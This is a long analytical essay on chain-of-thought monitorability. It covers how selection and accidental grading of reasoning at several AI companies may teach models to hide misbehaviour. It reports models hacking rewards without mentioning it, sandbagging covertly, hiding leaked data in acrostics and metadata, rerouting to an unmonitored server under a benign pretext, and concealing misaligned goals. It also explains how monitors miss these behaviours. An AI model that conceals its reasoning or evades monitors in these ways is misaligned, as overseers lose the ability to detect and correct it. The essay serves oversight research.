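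After training, the researchers would record each model's flagged rate, actual rate of misbehaviour and disclosure rate. If a typical flagged rate were 30%, 1,000 outputs per model would be enough to measure it to within about 5% of its value. With 64 models, the standard error of the correlation between misbehaviour and disclosure would be about 0.13, which is small enough to detect a strong tendency for models that misbehave more to disclose less.

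*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) provides a partial template for a selection test. It uses a statistical predictor to flag whole checkpoints for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that develops after narrow training, and compares the flags with separately measured rates of misalignment. A selection test would also keep the models that look best and measure their hidden misbehaviour.

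That step needs no more training. The researchers could repeatedly draw 16 models at random from the 64, keep the one with the lowest flagged rate and look up its labels. They would compare it with a randomly chosen model and with the model that misbehaved least. If selection works, hidden misbehaviour should fall along with the flagged rate. If it stays level or rises while the flagged rate falls, selection is favouring models that don't mention their misbehaviour.

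The same monitor could then be used as a penalty in separate runs. Comparing penalised and selected models at equal flagged rates would show how much more hidden misbehaviour, if any, direct pressure produces than selection does. Other runs could penalise outputs, to test whether spillover makes candidates differ more in how much they disclose, making it easier for selection to favour those that disclose less.

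Testing patching and repeated selection would take several rounds. In one version, engineers would close the loopholes that the monitor flagged and train again. In another, each round would start from the model selected in the previous one. In a control condition, engineers would close the same number of loopholes, chosen at random. The final measurements should include loopholes that nobody used for patching or selection. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become more honest or the engineers had merely fixed every hack they could see.

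## Accidental grading of reasoning at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody has published that selection experiment, but in 2026 three companies disclosed that they had accidentally put pressure on their models' reasoning. In each case, a grader received chains of thought that it should not have. This pressure was direct, but it is still useful evidence about weaker pressures, because two of the companies were training models they later released, and none had designed the training to produce a result. The accidents work as natural experiments, in which models get the treatment through circumstance rather than a researcher's choice.

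### A penalty for shortcuts at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came from it. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

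The last two figures are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the runs. The disclosure rate fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, but that doesn't show whether the model hacked more or less often. Neither does the 61%, which measures how often certain words appeared, because a model can take just as many shortcuts while using fewer of those words.

Two readings give very different totals. In one, hacking rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. In the other, the number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by 61%, in line with the words. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, the end would look like this:

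| | Start | Hacking rose 26% | Mentioned hacks fell 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 54 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 | 20 |

The first reading is more likely because it relies on what the model did. It also fits the drop in vocabulary if the model began discussing each hack more briefly or stopped discussing hacks it rejected. Total hacking therefore probably rose. Silent hacking rose on either reading, about fourfold on the first and a little under twofold on the second.

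In a similar Google run, after engineers had removed the grader's view of the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. Yan and Hewitt found that a flawed reward can make misbehaviour hard to monitor even when nobody penalises the reasoning, but the steady rate in this second run suggests that the penalty, an in-conflict reward in Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, caused the model's silence about hacks in the first. The increase in hack-like solutions may have a more ordinary cause, since models often get better at exploiting loopholes the longer they train on them.

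A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest flagged rate from this run would have chosen a worse model. If the monitor catches every hack that the model mentions and nothing else, then on the first reading the flagged rate falls by about 10% between the first checkpoint and the last. The developer would therefore keep the last checkpoint, which hacks a quarter more often than the first and hides four times as many hacks. A cruder monitor that searches for suspicious words would make the last checkpoint look even better.

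### Eight per cent of episodes at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

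The 8% counts every episode in which the reward code could see the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. A program that checks one cell of a finished spreadsheet would presumably return the same score whatever the model had written beforehand. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, and the tone of the reasoning could easily affect their scores. The share of episodes in which the reasoning changed the reward is therefore somewhere between almost zero and 8%.

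Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on two abilities that would help a model evade a monitor: reasoning without writing down the important parts, and keeping a secret while working.

Some of its tests offer weak evidence on this. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task alongside its main task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. One of those models, Opus 4.6, was trained with the same error, so the error can't be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview was also far more capable, which may be enough to explain the increase.

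In a second test, the model is told never to reveal a password, and another AI agent tries to extract it over a long conversation. Opus 4.6 did best, and Mythos Preview did about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2025) clarified in a December revision of the Opus 4.5 system card that the model was trained without using its chain of thought. If the error had taught models to keep secrets, Mythos Preview should have beaten Opus 4.5. But the comparison is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing Mythos Preview with a version trained without the error would be far more informative.

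Anthropic had made similar errors before. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a separate fault had already exposed chains of thought in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The article suggests that even so few samples could plausibly have influenced the model because of their timing. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to oversight, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. The article adds that preventing these errors was not one of Anthropic's top priorities, because its case for the safety of its models did not rely heavily on readable reasoning.

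Anthropic's update also describes less direct influences, including the filtering of training data. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models. Filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of those transcripts. If a filter discards transcripts whose reasoning looks bad, the new model learns only from those whose reasoning looks good, including any in which an older model misbehaved without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic presents this filtering as an exception to its rule against training on the reasoning.

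The earliest Claude models also had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and this influenced later models because each learned partly from the transcripts of the one before. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. Another possible source is feedback spillover. Mythos Preview sometimes writes something like its private reasoning in messages to the user, so training those messages to be pleasant could make the private reasoning more pleasant too.

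Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this last route matters more than the accidents. In an appendix to the article, he guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to training, which in effect optimises the chain of thought because the models do not sharply separate their thinking from their output. He expects such training mostly to change what a model writes down, not what it can work out without writing. If he is right, fixing the grading error would leave most of the pressure in place.

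### Small shares of samples at OpenAI

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of optimisation. In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that graders had received chains of thought in some earlier training runs. It discovered this when it scanned those runs with an automated system it had built to detect such graders.

The Mexican news site SDP Noticias lists three kinds of accidental grading in *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*. One penalised successful prompt injections, in which text planted in a document or web page gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions.

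| What the grader did | Models | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded useful work | GPT-5.4 Thinking | under 0.6% |
| Rewarded useful work | GPT-5.4 mini | under 1.5% |
| Penalised needless requests for confirmation | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | – |
| Penalised successful prompt injections | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | under 0.3% |

GPT-5.5 escaped the problem. OpenAI concluded that the grading had not significantly reduced its ability to monitor the affected models.

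These rewards were rarer than Google's penalty and probably less harmful. Rewarding useful work doesn't obviously favor reasoning that hides something. Google's penalty for prompt injections looks riskier, because a model that followed planted instructions might score better if its reasoning didn't mention them. Google's and OpenAI's runs therefore differ in the kind of pressure as well as the amount, so comparing their results doesn't show how much pressure is safe.

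OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings and revised them in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out OpenAI's evidence, which has three main parts.

OpenAI first compared a grader's grades with and without access to the chain of thought. The two sets of grades agreed about as often as those from two graders that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from that variation.

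OpenAI then tracked Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also deliberately graded the reasoning in experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. They did not substantially change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

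The Redwood reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a real possibility. The reviewer is still concerned about small effects in places where none of these measurements would detect them.

### Rare statements that an average would miss

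The review describes a scenario that fits all of OpenAI's published results. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories (complete records of a model's attempts at a task), the model mentions a misaligned goal of gaining power in its chain of thought. The grader gives those trajectories a lower reward and grades the rest normally. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but still has it.

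The comparison of graders would probably miss this. The reviewer suggests that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so even an extra percentage point of disagreement could go unnoticed. To distinguish 3.1% from 3.0% with reasonable confidence, OpenAI would need more than 200,000 comparisons of each kind, all using the same instructions. A targeted test would need only a few hundred chains of thought. OpenAI could write such statements into them and see whether the grades fell.

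The monitorability score has the same weakness. If a statement appears in one run in a thousand, its disappearance can change the monitor's verdict in at most 0.1% of runs, while sampling error in a 3,000-run test can be nearly a full percentage point. Guan and colleagues' own narrow penalty also barely changed the score.

How much training would this scenario involve? The reviewer takes the affected share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories to be 1.5%, so the penalised share of all trajectories is

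$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.000015$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too large. (That would be the right answer for 1% of 1.5%, a combination that appears in one of the review's footnotes.) SDP Noticias gives 1.5% as the limit for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With the lower figure, the penalised share is 0.6 in 100,000.

Even such a tiny share can amount to many trajectories. The reviewer supposes that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which 1.5 in 100,000 would be 150 million. If a trajectory averages 10,000 tokens, the grader would have penalised about 15,000 trajectories. That is more than the 10,000 attempts in the shorter runs by lukemarks and colleagues, which were long enough for a penalty on outputs to change a model's reasoning. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, the same share would be only about 80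 responses.

A simplified calculation shows why the number matters more than the share. Suppose that each penalised statement lowers the log-odds of the model making such a statement by a small step $s$, and that nothing else in training affects it. As the statement becomes rarer, the penalties arrive less often, so its decline slows. If the grader would have penalised $n$ statements at the original rate, the fraction of that rate that remains at the end is about

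$$\frac{1}{1 + sn}$$

With $s = 0.001$, about 6% of the original statements remain when $n = 15{,}000$ and about 93% when $n = 80$. The formula doesn't include the share of training that carried the penalty. Correcting the review's figure matters because $n = 150{,}000$ would leave under 1%, but 15,000 penalties would be enough for the scenario to work.

The value of $s$ is made up, and the assumption that nothing else affects the statement favors the scenario. If mentioning the goal helped the model do its tasks, the rest of training would reward the statement and counteract the pressure against it. A passing remark about wanting power probably doesn't help with most tasks, so the rest of training would do little to preserve it.

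The reviewer similarly assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its strength and to the number of training trajectories. On this view, if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in rewards (measured by standard deviation), training on a billion trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 in which it accounts for all of the variation. This should hold for the simplest learning algorithms with small updates. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against it in practice, but expects that the teams training the largest models know much more.

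Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may offer a better way to measure such pressures. It introduces a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. If applied to rare statements in the reasoning, the framework could provide an estimate of $s$ to replace the invented value.

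OpenAI's deliberate experiments are the best available answer to the objection because they affected more samples than the accidents did. The reviewer finds them convincing for the properties they covered. However, a model's tone of confidence is present in every chain of thought, and training could change it much faster or slower than something that appears in one in a thousand. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals.

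OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may well know that it didn't happen, since someone reading enough transcripts, or a model searching them for anomalies, would probably notice if one in every thousand contained a stated wish for power. They would be less likely to notice the loss of something milder. The size of the training run is also commercially sensitive. The reviewer thought OpenAI's case would seem reasonable to readers who trust it to fill these gaps honestly, but would not convince anyone who suspected it of choosing its evidence to reassure them.

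The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading suppressed concerning statements of this kind. If it did, monitoring would probably still work against most harmful actions, because the model would have learned not to mention its goals in passing but would still reason openly when it planned something damaging. The greater loss would be to developers' ability to tell whether something has gone wrong in training, because they look for signs of misaligned goals and would have unknowingly removed one. Later models trained on this model's outputs might also inherit the goal and the tendency not to mention it.

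The reviewer considers it very plausible that feedback spillover and training on older models' outputs both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading that OpenAI found, and warns against focusing too much on a ban on grading reasoning, which might not be enough. One commenter added that imitating old chains of thought might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the older model had hidden nothing.

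### Choosing between models after an accident

The effect of choosing one of a few candidates depends on how much they already differ in disclosure. The choice may therefore not be harmless, even if thousands of accidentally graded samples left OpenAI's monitorability scores unchanged.

OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is therefore more relevant to selection than its comparison of graders. If repeated runs of the same recipe end with nearly the same monitorability, a developer can't lose much monitorability by choosing among them. But one rerun of one model is weak evidence that runs are this similar, and runs of Yan and Hewitt's smallest model varied a great deal on their coding task. A stable average could also hide differences in the rare statements.

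An accidental fault can create differences between training runs that selection then acts on. If Google had not known about the fault and had compared its two runs by how often the reasoning mentioned hacking, the faulty run's reasoning would have looked much cleaner. Anyone who took this for better behaviour would have kept the faulty training set-up, and the next run would have started from a set-up that punishes disclosure. OpenAI found its own errors by searching the inputs to its graders for chains of thought, and a steady fall in monitor flags would have given it no reason to run that search.

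Selection can also be much stronger when someone repeats it with feedback. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to avoid detection, without changing any model's weights. A single attempt brought none of the hacks below the threshold for a severe alert. With up to 50 attempts, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic regards the 50-attempt test as unrealistically hard on the monitor because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor. Engineers who read a monitor's explanations and revise their training methods get some of the same feedback, though they aren't trying to evade the monitor.

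Google also lets its monitors influence development in a limited way. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says it avoids using their output as a training signal but uses their findings to help harden its systems. thezvi thinks such practices have not yet applied enough optimisation to degrade monitoring meaningfully, but he names indirect pressure as one possible reason monitoring is getting harder.

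Selection by people may be stronger than accidental grading when statements are rare. In the Redwood scenario, a grader lowers the reward of one trajectory among a great many. A person who reads a single chain of thought about seizing power might reject the whole model.

Suppose half of a company's candidate models mention such a goal in 0.1% of runs and the other half in 0.01%. The company reads 1,000 runs from each model and rejects any model that mentions the goal even once. About 37% of the first group and 90% of the second pass, so the second group makes up 71% of the models that pass. If the company reads 5,000 runs from each model, that share rises to 99%. The two groups might still have the same average monitorability score.

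The models flagged less often may have the goal less often, or they may only write about it less. We can't determine which by reading more transcripts, and the same is true of any low flagged rate.

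## Measurements of monitorability across training runs and model releases

To tell them apart, a tester needs tasks where something other than the reasoning shows what the model did. Guan and colleagues built their monitorability tests from three kinds of task.

In an intervention evaluation, testers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one version, the model gets a cybersecurity question and a warning that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject. Suppose it answers wrongly 10% of the time without the warning and 30% with it. The warning then accounts for two thirds of the wrong answers in the second group, although testers can't tell which ones, and the monitor should find signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning. The testers tell the monitor that the warning was present in both groups, so the monitor can distinguish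 them only by what the model wrote.

A process evaluation uses problems with very few ways to reach the answer. If a mathematics problem requires one of a handful of theorems, a model that solves it must have used one of them, and the monitor looks for that theorem. In an outcome-property evaluation, such as the coding task with no honest solution, the output itself shows whether the behavior the monitor looks for occurred.

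### Scoring a monitor

The two rates that Guan and colleagues multiply are known as the true positive rate (TPR), for real cases caught, and the true negative rate (TNR), for innocent cases passed. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and passes 95% of honest runs scores

$$0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$$

A more common measure is F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. But F1 also depends on how often the model misbehaves. If that happens in a share $p$ of runs, then

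$$F_1 = \frac{2p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + p + (1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}$$

Suppose a developer cuts a model's hacking rate from 50% to 2%, and the monitor still catches 80% of hacks and passes 95% of honest runs. F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.38, as if the model had become much harder to monitor, while the product of the two monitor rates stays at 0.76. F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If a model hacks in 90% of runs and the monitor flags everything, F1 is 0.95 and the product is 0.

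Guan and colleagues' monitors usually flag almost no innocent runs, so the product of the true positive and true negative rates depends mostly on the true positive rate. For a monitor that is given only the chain of thought, the true positive rate is close to the disclosure rate.

However, the score is harder to measure when a model rarely misbehaves. At a hacking rate of 2%, 500 runs contain about ten hacks, so the standard error on a true positive rate of 80% is about 13 percentage points. Guan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including neutral tasks, such as the theorem problems, which even a well-behaved model has to do. They hope that scores on these tasks also indicate how well a monitor would detect misbehaviour, and they found some correlation between scores on the two kinds of task in current models.

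### Reinforcement learning runs

Guan and colleagues also tracked the score as reinforcement learning progressed, up to the largest scale OpenAI was using in 2025. On average, monitorability did not materially decline.

Monitorability did seem to get worse on one test, which measures sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The test's score fell late in a large run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to sampling noise. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, but the testers had only 30 attempts at each problem with the sandbagging prompt and 30 without it. If a model gets a problem wrong 30% of the time either way, the two measured rates can easily differ by 12 percentage points by chance. On about half of such problems, the difference looks like sandbagging. The monitor finds no plan to sandbag in the reasoning, because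 there was none, and the test counts this as a miss.

The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to find problems on which the prompt has a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. Too few problems qualify under this rule from about step 600 onwards, so the researchers no longer report a score for that stage. The results therefore no longer show the apparent loss, but they also provide no evidence about whether the model would still have disclosed sandbagging late in training.

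The stable average is good evidence that a large amount of ordinary outcome-based training need not damage monitorability, but this evidence doesn't extend to every kind of reward. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* attributes inconsistent results in earlier work to differences in reward functions, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments a faulty reward left most misbehaviour undetected.

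### Controllability before GPT-6 Astra

These scores mostly reflect what a model writes when it has no strong reason to hide anything. Controllability measures how reliably a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to, which gives early warning of what the model could conceal. The CoT-Control test suite pairs more than 13,000 ordinary benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word that would normally come up in solving the problem.

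In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuringly low scores for current frontier models, from 0.1% to 15.4%, on following instructions about their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a score of 36.1% for an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times. The models scored far higher, between 37.8% and 69.3%, when the instructions concerned their final answers.

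OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought and that longer reasoning reduced this control. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce it. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as one small open model was trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability only slightly. OpenAI warned that nobody understood why controllability was low or knew whether it would stay low.

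The rate at which models followed the instruction rose in later releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, GPT-6 Astra followed it 60.9% of the time when its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Longer chains are harder to control, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.3% that The Decoder gives for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 10,000 characters, which is probably more than 2,000 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test and also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

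In one example, OpenAI asks models to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. Astra's reasoning describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but its answer is correct. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol discuss the instruction and then the question.

OpenAI also tested whether the models could hide reasoning that takes more than recall. It asked them to solve a mathematics problem in secret while doing a programming task, and chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for stray mathematics in the reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The test leaves many cases uncovered, because Bürger and colleagues found that a model can need its chain of thought and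 still leave out the revealing step.

### What else changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol under ordinary conditions, mostly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative chains of thought. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test, and many more of its chains of thought were very short or empty. When Astra wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared, but some remained on a few tests, including one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's stated opinion influences medical advice.

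Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, although not always for encouraging reasons. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential sales figures. Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. Astra scored as more monitorable because it was worse at hiding the leak. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra scored higher partly because Sol's honest reasoning often looked suspicious and caused false alarms. A difference between two scores can therefore come from either model or from the monitor, and OpenAI had to read transcripts to find out which.

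OpenAI then told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort contained none. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every successful attack.

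The results for sandbagging were worse. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told both models to underperform, and their accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Seeing the actions helps little because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not it is deliberate. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

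Astra can also lower its own monitorability score. When told to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, it hacked in ways that the monitor caught less often, whereas Sol's results barely changed. Telling Astra to be more monitorable had no effect. A developer who selects models for high monitorability scores therefore has to worry that the model may recognise the test. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57–83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use of OpenAI's coding tool.

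Monitorability may have continued to decline after GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Four influences on the reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. The study measured two proxies for monitorability, which were controllability and how well a model performs without any chain of thought.

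Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it to reason. The usual measure of success is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

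draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and performance without a chain of thought, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish theirs. If the relationship is causal, the part of monitorability that rests on necessity shrinks every time a company improves its base model, even if nobody at the company ever looks at a monitor.

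The result for reinforcement learning seems to contradict OpenAI's March finding that such training sharply lowers controllability, but both may be right. The open model in the March study trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards following instructions about style. A commercial model's reinforcement learning covers many more kinds of task, and some of them presumably reward following instructions exactly, which could make the model more likely to follow instructions about its reasoning too.

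Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that neither proxy measures monitorability itself. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Controllability is an ability that a model may or may not use.

### When reading the reasoning made a monitor worse

The UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor to check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame takes these figures from an OpenAI system card. The card does not include the number of records or a reason why the monitor missed more violations with the chain of thought.

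The gap of 32 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance unless the sample was tiny. With 20 violations in each condition, it would already be more than two standard errors. The missing true negative rates matter more. If the reasoning also stopped the monitor from flagging innocent records, that might have justified some of the loss. But with a true positive rate of 49%, the product of the true positive and true negative rates can't exceed 0.49, even with no false alarms. Without the reasoning, the product was $0.81 \times \mathrm{TNR}$, so the reasoning almost certainly lowered the score unless the monitor had been flagging about 40% or more of innocent records.

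Extra information can't hurt the best possible monitor, since that monitor could ignore it, so the problem must be how this monitor used the reasoning. Astra's reasoning may have made its actions sound legitimate. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra rerouted a model to an unmonitored server and presented the change as a narrow, permitted experiment. A monitor that saw everything let it through. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* describes research on the same danger.

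The institute notes that models from the same family may share blind spots, which could lead to correlated failures. It had little opportunity to check this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The British result comes from one monitor in one simulation. Guan and colleagues generally found that monitors did best when they saw everything, and in OpenAI's sabotage tests Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning. Even so, the British result shows another way a flagged rate can mislead. If a model breaks the rules in 4% of runs, this monitor would flag about 3.2% of all runs from the actions alone and 2.0% with the reasoning added, ignoring false alarms. A candidate could therefore look better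 either by leaving its misbehaviour out of its reasoning or by justifying it persuasively.

### Could selection explain the changes?

On the log-odds scale, which suits percentages near zero, the controllability of OpenAI's models rose by about 2.4 from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and by another 2.1 from Sol to Astra. Selection alone could explain the second rise if OpenAI had trained 16 candidates with the same recipe as Sol and kept the most controllable. For the best of 16 to score 2.1 above the median candidate, the standard deviation among candidates would have to be about 1.2. One candidate in six would then score above 38% and one in six below 6%.

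That is a lot of variation, and no company would choose the most controllable model on purpose. If OpenAI had instead chosen by flagged rate, and a low flagged rate had a correlation of 0.3 with high controllability, the standard deviation would have to be about 3.9, and one candidate in six would control more than 90% of its chains of thought. A choice among finished candidates can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

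Models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning is even harder to attribute to selection. The UK institute estimated how long a competition mathematics problem can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of solving it with no chain of thought. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, although the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Choosing models whose reasoning looks clean could make them write less, but it wouldn't enable them to solve problems eight times as long without writing.

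Selection could more easily have contributed to the fall in monitorability. If pressure towards clean reasoning were the main cause, we would expect Astra's chains of thought to reveal less than Sol's even at equal length, and mostly they don't. The exceptions include destructive actions, where candid reasoning would look worst, so this pressure may have had some effect there. Selection might also have made Astra's reasoning shorter, since a monitor has less to flag when a model writes less. But companies also have an obvious financial motive to keep reasoning short. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often gain much more monitorability, and lose only a little capability, by switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer, but would have to spend more on computing, which they call a monitorability tax.

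Korbak, who worked on these tests at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct pressure on the reasoning and architectural changes. The architecture has still attracted the most suspicion. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers more than once, allowing more steps of computation before the model has to write anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which makes the suspicion reasonable in general but doesn't show how much of Astra's change came from looping. Accidental grading is a weaker candidate, since it didn't happen to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI had a system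 for detecting it months before Astra's release.

If selection entered training, it most likely did so through model-generated data. A developer who trains on an older model's transcripts must choose which to keep. Each choice conveys only a few bits, but a developer can make millions of them, so that limit offers little protection. If monitors or preference models help choose, the new model learns from reasoning that looked acceptable to them. Even without filtering for appearance, the new model could gain control over its reasoning by imitating well-ordered examples. To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of a model on equal amounts of an older model's transcripts, one set filtered by a monitor and the other drawn at random.

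There is one reported case of OpenAI rejecting a whole model. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found more deception than in its predecessor and actions taken without users' permission. The rejection came after GPT-6 Astra's release, so it can't explain that model's decline. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, as we might expect if OpenAI had replaced a model that misbehaved openly with one that disclosed less. But a single rejection carries at most one bit of information, and the reported reasons concern what the model did and told users. OpenAI also planned more reinforcement learning before building later models on the same system. Any of the four influences in its November study could also have produced GPT-6.2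 Astra's result.

### Comparing companies

Differences between companies are no easier to attribute. Greenblatt conjectures that Claude models disclose less mainly because of optimisation other than the grading accidents. The available measurements are consistent with this but do not test it. Guan and colleagues found that, on tests without tools and at the highest reasoning settings, OpenAI's models tended to be more monitorable than the other companies' models they tried. In the March study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest controllability and DeepSeek R1 the lowest. In an older Anthropic experiment that Exame describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases in which it used one, compared with 39% for R1.

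The comparison with R1 also counts against a simple version of Greenblatt's explanation. DeepSeek put direct pressure on R1's reasoning, yet R1 had almost no control over what it wrote there, so the kind of optimisation evidently matters. Anthropic could test the conjecture by training one model without the accidental grading and another without the preference training that Greenblatt suspects, then comparing their disclosure rates.

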